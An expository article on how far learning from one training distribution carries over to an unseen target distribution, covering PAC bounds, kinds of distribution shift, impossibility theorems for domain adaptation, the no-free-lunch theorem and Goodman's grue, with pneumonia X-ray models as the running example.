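# Generalisation when deployment data cannot be collected in advance: what one training distribution can and cannot teach

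## What does a training set guarantee, and when does the guarantee stop?

Machine learning means building predictors from examples. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs an input with its correct label, and a learning method searches for a rule that will also label new inputs correctly. Statistical learning theory can guarantee this success on new inputs, called generalisation, from a modest number of examples if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. In practice, they often come from a different hospital, a different country or a later year. Engineers can sometimes collect data from the new source and adjust the predictor before they use it. When they cannot, as is clearest when the new source lies in the future, they have only the old data and their assumptions about how the two sources are related.

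### The parts of a learning problem

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 42,396 films from 12,904 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The input x is a film and the label y is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The hospital's patients, scanners and referral habits make some films common and others rare. A probability distribution describes this mathematically by assigning a probability to every combination of film and label. A domain is one such distribution over inputs and labels. The training distribution, S, produces the training examples, and the target distribution, T, produces the cases on which the model will be used. Any difference between S and T is a distribution shift.

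A sample is a finite set of m examples from a distribution. The standard theory takes them to be independent draws, which real records satisfy only roughly, since two films of one patient resemble each other. (Zech and colleagues kept all of a Mount Sinai patient's films on one side of the split between training and test data for this reason.) A predictor h is a function that takes an input and returns a label. Its error on a distribution D is the probability of a wrong answer on a random case:

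err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this number directly, because it covers every film the hospital might ever produce. The training error, the share of the m examples that h gets wrong, is easy to compute. The hypothesis class H is the set of predictors the method chooses from, for instance all settings of the weights in a neural network. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training examples and picks the member of H with the lowest average loss on them, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction.

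### The guarantee for a finite class

The usual framework for judging how much a low training error reveals about the true error is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in his 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both hedges in the name are necessary. A learner cannot rule out rare corner cases without seeing nearly everything, so the theory allows for a small error ε. The sample may also be unrepresentative by chance, so it also allows for a small probability δ of failing altogether.

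For a finite class the result is short. The lecture notes *PAC Learning* (2025), from the University of Illinois, state it for a predictor that labels all m training examples correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a predictor has error at most ε if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The course slides *Learning Theory Part 1*, from UW-Madison, credit this bound to a 1987 paper by Blumer and co-workers. In the proof, a predictor is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad predictor labels one random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent cases correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad predictors, so the probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

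Suppose the class contains a million predictors and ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is 13.82, ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.01 is about 1,842. A hospital with that many labelled films can choose any predictor in the class that fits them all and be 99% confident that it errs on at most one film in a hundred. The required sample depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a thousand times as many predictors would require just 691 more films. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles the sample.

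A second theorem in the University of Illinois notes covers the common case where the class contains no perfect predictor. If m is at least (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²), then with probability 1 − δ the training error of every predictor in H lies within ε of its true error. With the same million predictors and tolerances, that takes about 95,600 films.

Many classes are infinite, and for these the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the class size. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points (not all on one line) under every labelling, but cannot do this for any set of four points.

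These bounds hold in the worst case, and UW-Madison warns that they are generally not tight. They are useless as they stand for large neural networks. Seven million 32-bit weights give a class of 2 to the power 224 million predictors, for which the first formula requires about 15 billion films. Practitioners instead train on part of the data and test the finished model on the rest. This amounts to applying the second theorem to a class with one member, so about 1,060 test films are enough to estimate the model's error to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

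### The step that needs one distribution

Theorists call the PAC guarantee distribution-free because it holds for any distribution, but the training examples and the cases used to measure error must come from the same one. The proof uses this requirement only in claiming that a bad predictor passes each training case with probability below 1 − ε. A predictor is bad if its error is high on the cases of interest, while its chance of passing a training case depends on the training distribution S. If the cases of interest come from a different distribution T, a predictor can be wrong on half of them and still make no mistakes on S. It then fits the sample with probability 1 for every m, and more films from the old hospital will not expose it. A held-out test set has the same limitation when it comes from S. Servedio's analogy is an animal that has learned which plants are edible in the savannah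 and then finds itself in a rain forest.

Zech and colleagues tested models on films from hospitals outside their training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased film above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on films from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored 0.756 on films from Indiana, but these included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop from 0.802 could be chance. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH films scored 0.931 on new films from the same mixture, as the theory would lead us to hope, and 0.815 on the Indiana films.

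Newer models show similar losses. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on 191,027 films from Stanford and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points. The size of the drop is uncertain because the in-house figures come from 202 films, and one network's confidence intervals on the two test sets overlap for collapsed lung.

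The theorem does not cover performance outside the training distribution, where a model can also do as well or better. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH films and found that its average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports.

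### Kinds of shift

One can write a joint distribution of inputs and labels as p(x)p(y|x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each label given that input, or as p(y)p(x|y), the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs with that label. Each standard kind of shift is a change in one of these four factors.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients had a mean age of 63 and NIH's a mean age of 47, so the mix of older and younger chests in their films differs. This is covariate shift if a given film has the same label probabilities at both hospitals.

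In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recommends this assumption where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. If a film shows a pattern ten times as common in pneumonia as in its absence, Bayes' rule puts the probability of pneumonia at about 84% with Mount Sinai's rate and about 11% with NIH's.

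The input-label rule can also change by itself, so that the correct label for the same input changes. Dive into Deep Learning calls this concept shift and gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise. In the X-ray case, a hospital that adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia would change the rule while the films stayed the same.

Real moves mix these kinds of shift, but performance figures can sometimes rule out one of them as the sole cause. Under pure label shift, diseased films look the same as before, so a fixed threshold should catch the same share of them. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the network of Chapagai and colleagues caught 42.4% of the films with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films well, with an AUC above 0.82. Oedema was more common in the Stanford set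 (17% against 2%), but a change in frequency alone cannot explain that drop, so the films or the standard of labelling must also have changed. The pneumonia classifier in *NeuroPlast*, trained on children in Guangzhou, made the opposite error on films from Qatar and Bangladesh, flagging too many normal films as pneumonia. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 59.4% of the normal films, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%.

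Matching patients is another way to separate the causes. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares performance across five hospitals, holding out one at a time, and then repeats the comparison using only outside patients who resemble those in the development data. Four hospitals showed a gap between internal and external performance. Matching reduced or eliminated the gap at three of them, which suggests that a different mix of patients caused it. At the fourth, the gap largely remained. The paper suggests that the model may be less reliable than its internal tests indicated, though a change in the input-label rule could produce the same result.

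Even when the rule is stable, the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs it can produce, must include the target inputs. Suppose patients under 40 supply 10% of the training films and 40% of the target films. Counting each of their films six times in training corrects the imbalance, since 60 parts in 150 is 40%. If they supply none of the training films, no weighting can correct it, because there are no films to weight. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but with no healthy older men in the sample, it could not learn what their blood looks like.

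### What is known of the target

Researchers distinguish several learning settings by the data available from the target domain. The table adapts comparisons from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) and *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) to a model meant for a new hospital, B.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Target data before or during use | In the hospital example |
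|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | One domain | Target is the same domain | B trains on its own films |
| Domain adaptation with target labels | One or more other domains | Some labelled cases | B's radiologists label a few hundred films |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | One or more other domains | Unlabelled inputs | B sends films without diagnoses |
| Test-time training | One or more other domains | A few unlabelled inputs, at the moment of use | The model adjusts itself to B's first films |
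| Multi-source domain generalisation | Several other domains | None | Hospitals A, C and D supply films; B supplies nothing |
| Single-source domain generalisation | One other domain | None | Only hospital A supplies films |

The most important distinction is between domain adaptation and domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, the engineer can use films from B, even unlabelled ones, to see how B's inputs differ from A's, then reweight or retrain accordingly. In domain generalisation, the engineer must finish training before any film from B is available. Zhou and colleagues trace the formal problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and co-workers on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. Measurements differ from patient to patient, and collecting training data for each new patient was impractical. Muandet and co-workers later named the field.

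Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a method has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training domains and the target, because nothing is known about the target. Without such an assumption, the target labels could be the exact reverse of the training labels. Most research has studied training on several domains, which lets a method check which regularities persist from one domain to the next. A method trained on a single domain can't make that comparison. A hospital that trains a model on its own past records and uses it on next year's patients may well be in this position, even though the model is never used anywhere else.

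## Why can data from one distribution say nothing about another?

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model only on adults' chest X-rays and opens a children's ward the following year. The model will label every child's X-ray, although it was trained on none. A short argument shows how much error the model risks on these X-rays, and it holds for any learning method and any number of adult X-rays.

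### Two worlds with one training set

Let q be the probability that a case from the target distribution T lies outside the support of the training distribution S. Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, have the same S and the same target inputs. In both worlds, a rule f gives the correct label for every input inside the support. Outside the support, the correct label is f(x) in world A and the opposite of f(x) in world B. Let err_A(h) and err_B(h) be the error of a predictor h on the target cases in each world.

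1. S produces the same examples with the same probabilities in both worlds, so a learning method cannot behave differently in A and B. From a given sample it returns the same predictor h.
2. For an input outside the support, h gives one of two labels, which is right in one world and wrong in the other.
3. The cases outside the support have total probability q, and each counts as an error in exactly one world. So err_A(h) + err_B(h) ≥ q.
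4. Two numbers that add up to at least q cannot both be smaller than q/2.

If 30% of next year's films show children, the model mislabels at least 15% of all films in one of the two worlds. Training on a million more films of adults would not lower that figure. Different samples lead to different predictors, but the inequality also holds for the average over samples. Every method therefore has an average error of at least q/2 in one of the two worlds, where q is the share of films that show children.

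The bound cannot be raised, because a method that predicted f correctly inside the support and tossed a fair coin for each child's film would have an average error of exactly q/2 in both worlds. With more than two labels, the risk grows. For ten possible diagnoses, we can construct ten worlds such that any guess outside the support is right in only one of them, so the error is at least 0.9q, or 27%, in at least one world.

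Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, since each has a single rule that links films to labels. Unlabelled films from the children's ward would not help either, because the films look the same in A and B. The engineer needs some children's diagnoses, or an assumption that connects children's films to adults'.

### The same inputs with every label reversed

Training films that cover every kind of patient would make q zero, but the rule itself can still change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case with photos of cats and dogs. The photos keep their distribution, and from some day on every "cat" counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat:

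p_T(x) = p_S(x), but p_T(y|x) = 1 − p_S(y|x).

A classifier that was wrong on 4% of the photos is now wrong on 96%. Any predictor's error rates in this world and in one where nothing changes add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Inspecting the new photos without their labels can't reveal which world they came from. The covariate shift assumption excludes this case by definition, and full coverage excludes worlds A and B, so both assumptions are needed to exclude both cases.

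### Grue, and a pixel that never varied

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1946 and restated it in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* with an invented colour word, "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) uses a version in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter. Every emerald found to be green so far has also been grue, because the date has not yet come. All the evidence that emeralds are green is therefore equally good evidence that they are grue, but the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald from 2030 on. In the terms used above, the training distribution covers the time before 2030, the target distribution covers the time from then on, and q is 1.

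Aaronson and his co-authors turn the riddle into an image classifier. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. At least two rules fit all of the photos:

| Photo | Top-left pixel | Rule 1: the animal | Rule 2: the animal, reversed if the pixel is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red (training) | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red (training) | Dog | Dog |
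| Cat | Yellow (new) | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow (new) | Dog | Cat |

If x is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and y is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one, the animal rule is x and the reversing rule is x ⊕ y ("exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1). Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent both rules almost equally easily. Both also belong to the hypothesis class and fit the sample, so the PAC guarantee applies to both, but only for photos with a red pixel.

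Nobody seriously expects a real classifier to fail in this way. The usual explanation is Occam's razor, which favours the simpler hypothesis that emeralds stay green over one in which they switch colour on a particular date. Goodman replied that simplicity depends on vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to describe our green as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them green would be the hypothesis with an unexplained switch.

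The same exchange works for the photos. We can describe each photo by y and a new feature z = x ⊕ y instead of by x and y. This loses no information, because x = z ⊕ y. The reversing rule is then z, while the animal rule needs both z and y. A learner that prefers the rule with the fewest features will choose the animal rule under the original description and the reversing rule under the new one, even though the photos are the same.

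Kolmogorov complexity, a more formal measure of simplicity, has the same weakness. It is the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs a given piece of data. Switching to another general-purpose language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That constant hardly matters when one hypothesis is millions of bits longer than another, but the two photo rules differ by only a few bits, so the choice of language can decide which counts as simpler.

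Aaronson and colleagues favour hypotheses that depend on few features, and they prove a theorem on that basis. For them, "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on the kind of stone and the time. They openly assume that a learner receives the world already divided into distinguished features, such as what it sees and what it hears. This division is part of the learner's inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer one predictor over another that fits the training data equally well) and does not come from the training data.

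### What unlabelled target data leave open

Engineers who work on domain adaptation have more to go on, since they can look at unlabelled inputs from the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions make that enough. In their model, a learner receives m labelled examples from S and n unlabelled inputs from T, and returns a predictor h. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

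err_T(h) ≤ err_T(H) + ε,

where err_T(H) is the lowest target error that any predictor in the hypothesis class H achieves. A set of assumptions suffices if one learner can meet every ε and δ, with sample sizes that work for all pairs of distributions satisfying the assumptions. They studied three:

- Covariate shift: p(y|x) is the same in S and T.
- Similar inputs: the two input distributions are hard for the class to tell apart. The measure is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to a set of inputs, taken over all sets on which two predictors in H disagree.
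- A good joint predictor: the smallest value of err_S(h) + err_T(h) over the class, which they write as λ, is low.

| Assumptions | Enough for successful learning? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and similar inputs | No |
| Covariate shift and a good joint predictor | No |
| Similar inputs and a good joint predictor | Yes, by an error bound from 2006 |

Each "no" is a theorem that for any learning method, however large m and n are, some labelling rule satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Covariate shift, the most popular of the three assumptions, cannot replace either of the other two and adds nothing when both hold.

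The proof for covariate shift and similar inputs uses points on a line. Let H contain the threshold rules, which label every number below some t as 1 and the rest as 0. There are twelve evenly spaced points, numbered 0 to 11. Training examples come from the six odd points, all labelled 0, and target cases come from the six even points. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and because odd and even points alternate, the numbers of each in any interval differ by at most one. The probabilities that the training distribution S and the target distribution T give to the interval therefore differ by at most one sixth. With a thousand points of each kind, they differ by at most a thousandth, so adding points can make the inputs as similar as we like.

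Now let all the even points have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both because no point is both odd and even, so the labels never conflict. The labelled and unlabelled samples look the same in both worlds, and every target case lies outside the training support, so with q = 1 the error is at least 1/2 in one of them. In each world some threshold labels the target perfectly, but in the world where the even points have label 1, no threshold does well on odd and even points together, and with twelve points λ is 5/6. Of the three assumptions, only requiring a good joint predictor would exclude that world.

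The proof for covariate shift and a good joint predictor also shows that reweighting, the usual correction for covariate shift, can fail. Reweighting gives more weight to training cases that resemble the target. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which mislabels only the top tenth of the training cases. Reweighting favours that top tenth, where the training labels are all 1, and moves the threshold to 1. If the target labels are 1, reweighting makes no mistakes and ordinary training gets every case wrong. If they are 0, the reverse happens. (The proof alternates training and target points in the top tenth, so that no input appears in both and covariate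 shift still holds.) In both cases λ, the lowest combined training and target error of any one threshold, is at most 0.2. The engineer also has the same data in both cases, and so cannot tell from it whether to reweight.

Both proofs use training and target inputs that never overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the result does not depend on this separation. One can give every target point a tiny probability in training, so that the supports coincide, and a sample of any ordinary size will still almost certainly miss those points.

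Even a generous overlap can fail to help. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the samples must grow with the number of possible inputs under assumptions that seem to give the answer away. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in training as in the target, and the hypothesis class has just two members, "always 1" and "always 0", one of which is perfect on the target. One labelled target case would settle which. Without it, according to the statement of the theorem by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, no algorithm can guarantee error ε with failure probability δ (for ε + δ below 1/2) if

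m + n < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels already give 2^100 inputs. With ε and δ both 0.1, the learner needs about 870 trillion examples.

A simple case explains the square root. Suppose half of all pictures have label 1 and half have label 0, in no discernible pattern. Training pictures come from both halves and target pictures from only one. The learner can tell which half the unlabelled target pictures come from only if one of them also appears in the labelled sample. Such an overlap becomes likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of pictures. Similar pictures don't help, because the learner may not assume that they have similar labels.

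A learner with no target inputs, as in domain generalisation, can fail even when it knows the correct label of every input. Redko and colleagues include a 2012 theorem that shows this with three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1 and equally common in training. The target consists of the middle point and one of the two ends, in equal shares. The learner must return a predictor with a single straight boundary, and no such predictor can label both ends 1 and the middle 0. It therefore gets at least one point wrong, so its error is at least 1/2 on one of the two possible targets, even though a single straight boundary could label either target perfectly on its own. A few unlabelled target inputs would show which end matters. A richer class of predictors would also remove the difficulty, because it could label all three points correctly.

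### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the most famous impossibility result in machine learning, which does not involve a shift between distributions. He compared algorithms by their error on inputs absent from the training set and showed that, loosely speaking, each of any two algorithms has the lower error on equally many target rules. By the same count, cross-validation, which tests several methods on held-out parts of the data and keeps the best, has no general advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

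In its simplest exact form, the theorem concerns a finite set of inputs, two possible labels and a training sample that leaves some inputs out. Average over all possible ways to label the inputs, giving each the same weight. Then every learning method has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. After tasting six of them, a learner must predict whether the other two are tasty, and there are four ways the truth could turn out. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last, which averages to half. (The result is for counting wrong labels and need not hold for other measures of loss.)

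Learning theorists often use a version about a single task instead of an average over tasks. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that for any learner, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. The proof makes every input equally likely, labels the inputs at random, and finds an average error of at least 1/4. This follows from the q/2 bound, because q is at least 0.5 when the sample covers at most half of the inputs, even though training and test cases come from the same distribution.

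The conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good follows only if all labellings are equally likely, which is a very strong assumption. It treats the label of each input as a fair coin toss, so the labels of six bowls carry no information about the other two. Anyone who makes this assumption has therefore already assumed the sceptical conclusion. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that learning is impossible in such a scenario, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the assumption unmotivated.

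The theorem does not contradict the PAC guarantee either, which is that error will be low if the learner finds a predictor in its class that fits the sample. If the labels were random, the learner would almost never find such a predictor. A class of a million predictors can match at most a million of the 2^1,842 ways to label 1,842 different films, a fraction of less than one in 2^1,822. A good fit from a small class is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not random.

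One can still make the narrower claim that no method that works from data alone succeeds on every problem, so every such method has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods, including ordinary training, also take a hypothesis class from the user as input. One can then justify the method relative to that class. Choosing the predictor with the lowest training error comes close to the best the class can do, while choosing the one with the highest error does not. This justification still assumes that training and target cases come from the same distribution.

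### Worst cases and typical cases

The main reply to all of these results is that they describe worst cases, or averages over mostly absurd cases, that real problems don't resemble. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this argument using compression. Almost all possible labellings are patternless. Fewer than one in a million can come from a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list of labels, because there are too few short programs. Yet the labellings people care about are compressible, and the paper argues that neural networks have a bias towards the same kind of structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a universal bias towards compressible problems would work in every domain of interest.

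Hospital data are also evidence against treating the worst case as normal. The Mount Sinai pneumonia model did worse at NIH but still much better than guessing, and the network trained at NIH did better in Hanoi than at NIH itself. If the labels of unfamiliar films had been reversed, both models would have done worse than guessing at the new hospitals.

The reply must assume that the learner's bias matches the problems it will meet. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this requirement as a formula in which performance depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the actual distribution of target rules, given the training set. For a new distribution, the match must extend to inputs outside the training support, where compression is a much weaker argument. Compression rules out random labellings, but it does little to separate "the animal" from "the animal,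 reversed if the pixel is yellow", because both rules compress extremely well.

Sometimes the simpler rule is the wrong one. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector quickly learned to recognise that texture, so it did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. A preference for simple rules would have encouraged this failure, though the account is an anecdote without figures.

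Bayes' rule quantifies the dependence on assumptions. Worlds A and B give the same probability to every possible training set, so training does not change the odds between them. Suppose two engineers both predict as if world A were true. The one who considers world B 1% likely expects the children's films to add 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percentage points, to the error. The one who considers the worlds equally likely expects the films to add 15 points. Collecting more adult films cannot show which engineer is right. Experience with earlier models on new wards might, provided that the next ward resembles the earlier ones.

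## Which assumptions let learning from one distribution carry over to another?

The children's films in worlds A and B had opposite labels, and no amount of adult data could show which world was real. Choosing between them requires an added assumption. Researchers have proved guarantees under four kinds of assumption: the training data overlap with the target, the two distributions are close, the correct rule depends on few features, or the rule has a known mathematical form. The guarantees differ in how much of the world can change and in how much of the assumption an engineer can check before any target data arrive.

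### Overlap

Suppose children make up 5% of the films at a new hospital but only 0.1% of the training films. They are fifty times rarer in training, though not absent. The weight ratio r measures the worst imbalance of this kind. For an error level ε, take every set E of inputs that has probability at least ε under the target distribution T, and divide its probability under the training distribution S by its probability under T. The smallest result is r:

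r = min Pr_S[E] / Pr_T[E], over all sets E with Pr_T[E] ≥ ε.

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and with ε = 0.01 the children alone reduce it to 0.02 or less. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012) introduced it in *Domain adaptation* while asking whether a larger sample can make up for one drawn from the wrong distribution.

If r is above zero, it can. Assume covariate shift, so that one rule f gives the correct labels under both distributions, and let E be the set of inputs on which a predictor h disagrees with f. If h has target error e, and e is at least ε, then E has probability e under T and therefore at least e × r under S. With r = 0.02, a predictor that is wrong on 1% of target films must be wrong on at least 0.02% of training films, so a large enough training sample will expose it. Aaronson and colleagues note that the classical proof needs nothing else, and that it goes through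 with rε in place of ε. The finite-class guarantee becomes

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rε).

The number of films sufficient for a million predictors rises from 1,842 to about 92,100. If r is 0, as when the training set contains no children, no sample size is large enough.

The guarantee is much weaker when the model makes some mistakes in training. A model that mislabels every child's film and nothing else has a training error of only 0.1% but a target error of 5%. In general, the target error can be as high as the training error divided by r, so with r = 0.02, a training error of 1% allows a target error of up to 50%.

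The overlap argument needs the hypothesis class to contain one predictor that labels both distributions correctly. The theorem of Ben-David and Urner covers a case without one. Every input was at least half as likely in training as in the target, but the learner still needed trillions of examples. The class contained a predictor that was perfect on the target but none that fitted the training data, so the learner could not identify the perfect predictor by its low training error.

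Older results use the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), the factor by which a single input becomes more common. If it never exceeds B, then r is at least 1/B. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) points out that a bounded density ratio requires the target's support to lie inside that of the training distribution, so these results do not describe extrapolation. The weight ratio is slightly less strict because it ignores sets with probability below ε. If 0.5% of target films are of a kind absent from training and the rest are distributed as before, r at ε = 0.01 is still about 0.5.

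Density ratios also multiply across independent features. If each of twenty features has a value that is 1.25 times as common in the target distribution as in the training distribution, an input with all twenty values is 1.25^20, or about 87, times as common. Modest changes in many features can leave little overlap between the two distributions.

Nobody can compute r from the training data alone. Admission statistics might show how many children to expect, but the definition covers every set of inputs, including those nobody has thought to name. Engineers can improve r before deployment by collecting more of whatever is rare. If children are the worst-covered group, raising their share of the training films from 0.1% to 1% reduces the required sample size by a factor of ten.

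### Closeness

Another assumption is that the two distributions are nearly alike in the ways that matter to the hypothesis class H. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound of this kind, which holds for every predictor h in H:

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The last two terms appeared in the impossibility theorems. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference between S and T in how often two predictors in H disagree. The joint error, λ, is the sum of the training and target errors of h*, the predictor in H that makes this sum smallest.

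The proof takes three steps.

1. When h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus the probability that h and h* disagree under T.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that probability exceeds the corresponding one under S by at most half the divergence.
3. When h and h* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree under S with probability at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Adding everything up gives the bound.

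Suppose a model has a training error of 4%, the rate at which any two predictors disagree differs by at most 6 percentage points between the old hospital and the new one, and some predictor has an error of 1% at the old hospital and 2% at the new one. Then the model's error at the new hospital is at most 4 + 6 + (1 + 2) = 13%.

An engineer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. If the best classifier mislabels 40% of each hospital's films, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, which adds 20 points to the bound. If it separates the films perfectly, the divergence is 2 and the bound exceeds 100%. (The classifier has to come from the class of disagreements between members of H, and finding the best one is usually intractable, so in practice engineers settle for an approximation.)

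The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error. For a VC dimension of 10, the theorem's margin at 95% confidence is 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled films from each hospital, and 7 points with a million from each.

A richer class may contain a better joint predictor, which lowers λ, but it also has more ways to tell the domains apart, which increases the measured distance between them. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with training and target points that a linear classifier could not separate but a non-linear one separated fairly well. The two domains are therefore close for the linear class and distant for the non-linear one.

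Neural networks are a rich class of rules, and a change in a single pixel can make the bound uninformative for them. In the earlier example of cat and dog photos, the top-left pixel was always red in training. If it is always yellow in the target, the class contains one rule that identifies the animal correctly and another that does the same but swaps the labels when the pixel is yellow. These rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every target photo, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even though the first rule makes no mistakes on either distribution and λ is therefore 0.

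The bound cannot be tighter here because it covers every predictor in the class, however unlikely the learner is to choose it, and the reversing rule gets every target photo wrong. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the divergence is almost never small in the cases people care about.

The joint error λ is harder to check than the divergence because it depends on target labels. In the earlier example with twelve points on a line, half the divergence was 1/6, and a threshold that labelled every point 0 had no training error. For the same unlabelled data, the bound was 1/6 if the target labels were all 0 (λ = 0) and 1 if they were all 1 (λ = 5/6). About two thirds of the entries in Redko and colleagues' table of adaptation bounds contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data. With no target data at all, the divergence is also unknown, so the bound can be used to explain a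 failure afterwards but not to rule one out beforehand.

### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues avoid the pixel problem by asking for agreement only on the features that matter. Suppose each input has n features. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let the correct rule f be k-sparse, and let d be the VC dimension of the rules that the learner considers on any k features. Their theorem requires a sample of order

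(d + k log n) / ε,

up to a constant and a factor of log(1/(δε)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits such a sample has error at most ε on the training distribution. It also has error at most ε on every target distribution that gives the same joint distribution to the features used by f or h, however much the other features change.

The proof combines the ordinary guarantee with the observation that whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same joint distribution in S and T, h and f are equally likely to disagree in both, so the target error equals the training error.

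The term k log n reflects the extra examples needed when the learner doesn't know which features matter, and it is small. Suppose the features are binary and k is 3. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features out of 1,000, and 256 possible rules for each choice. With ε and δ at 0.01, the finite-class formula gives about 2,900 examples. With a million features, it gives about 5,000.

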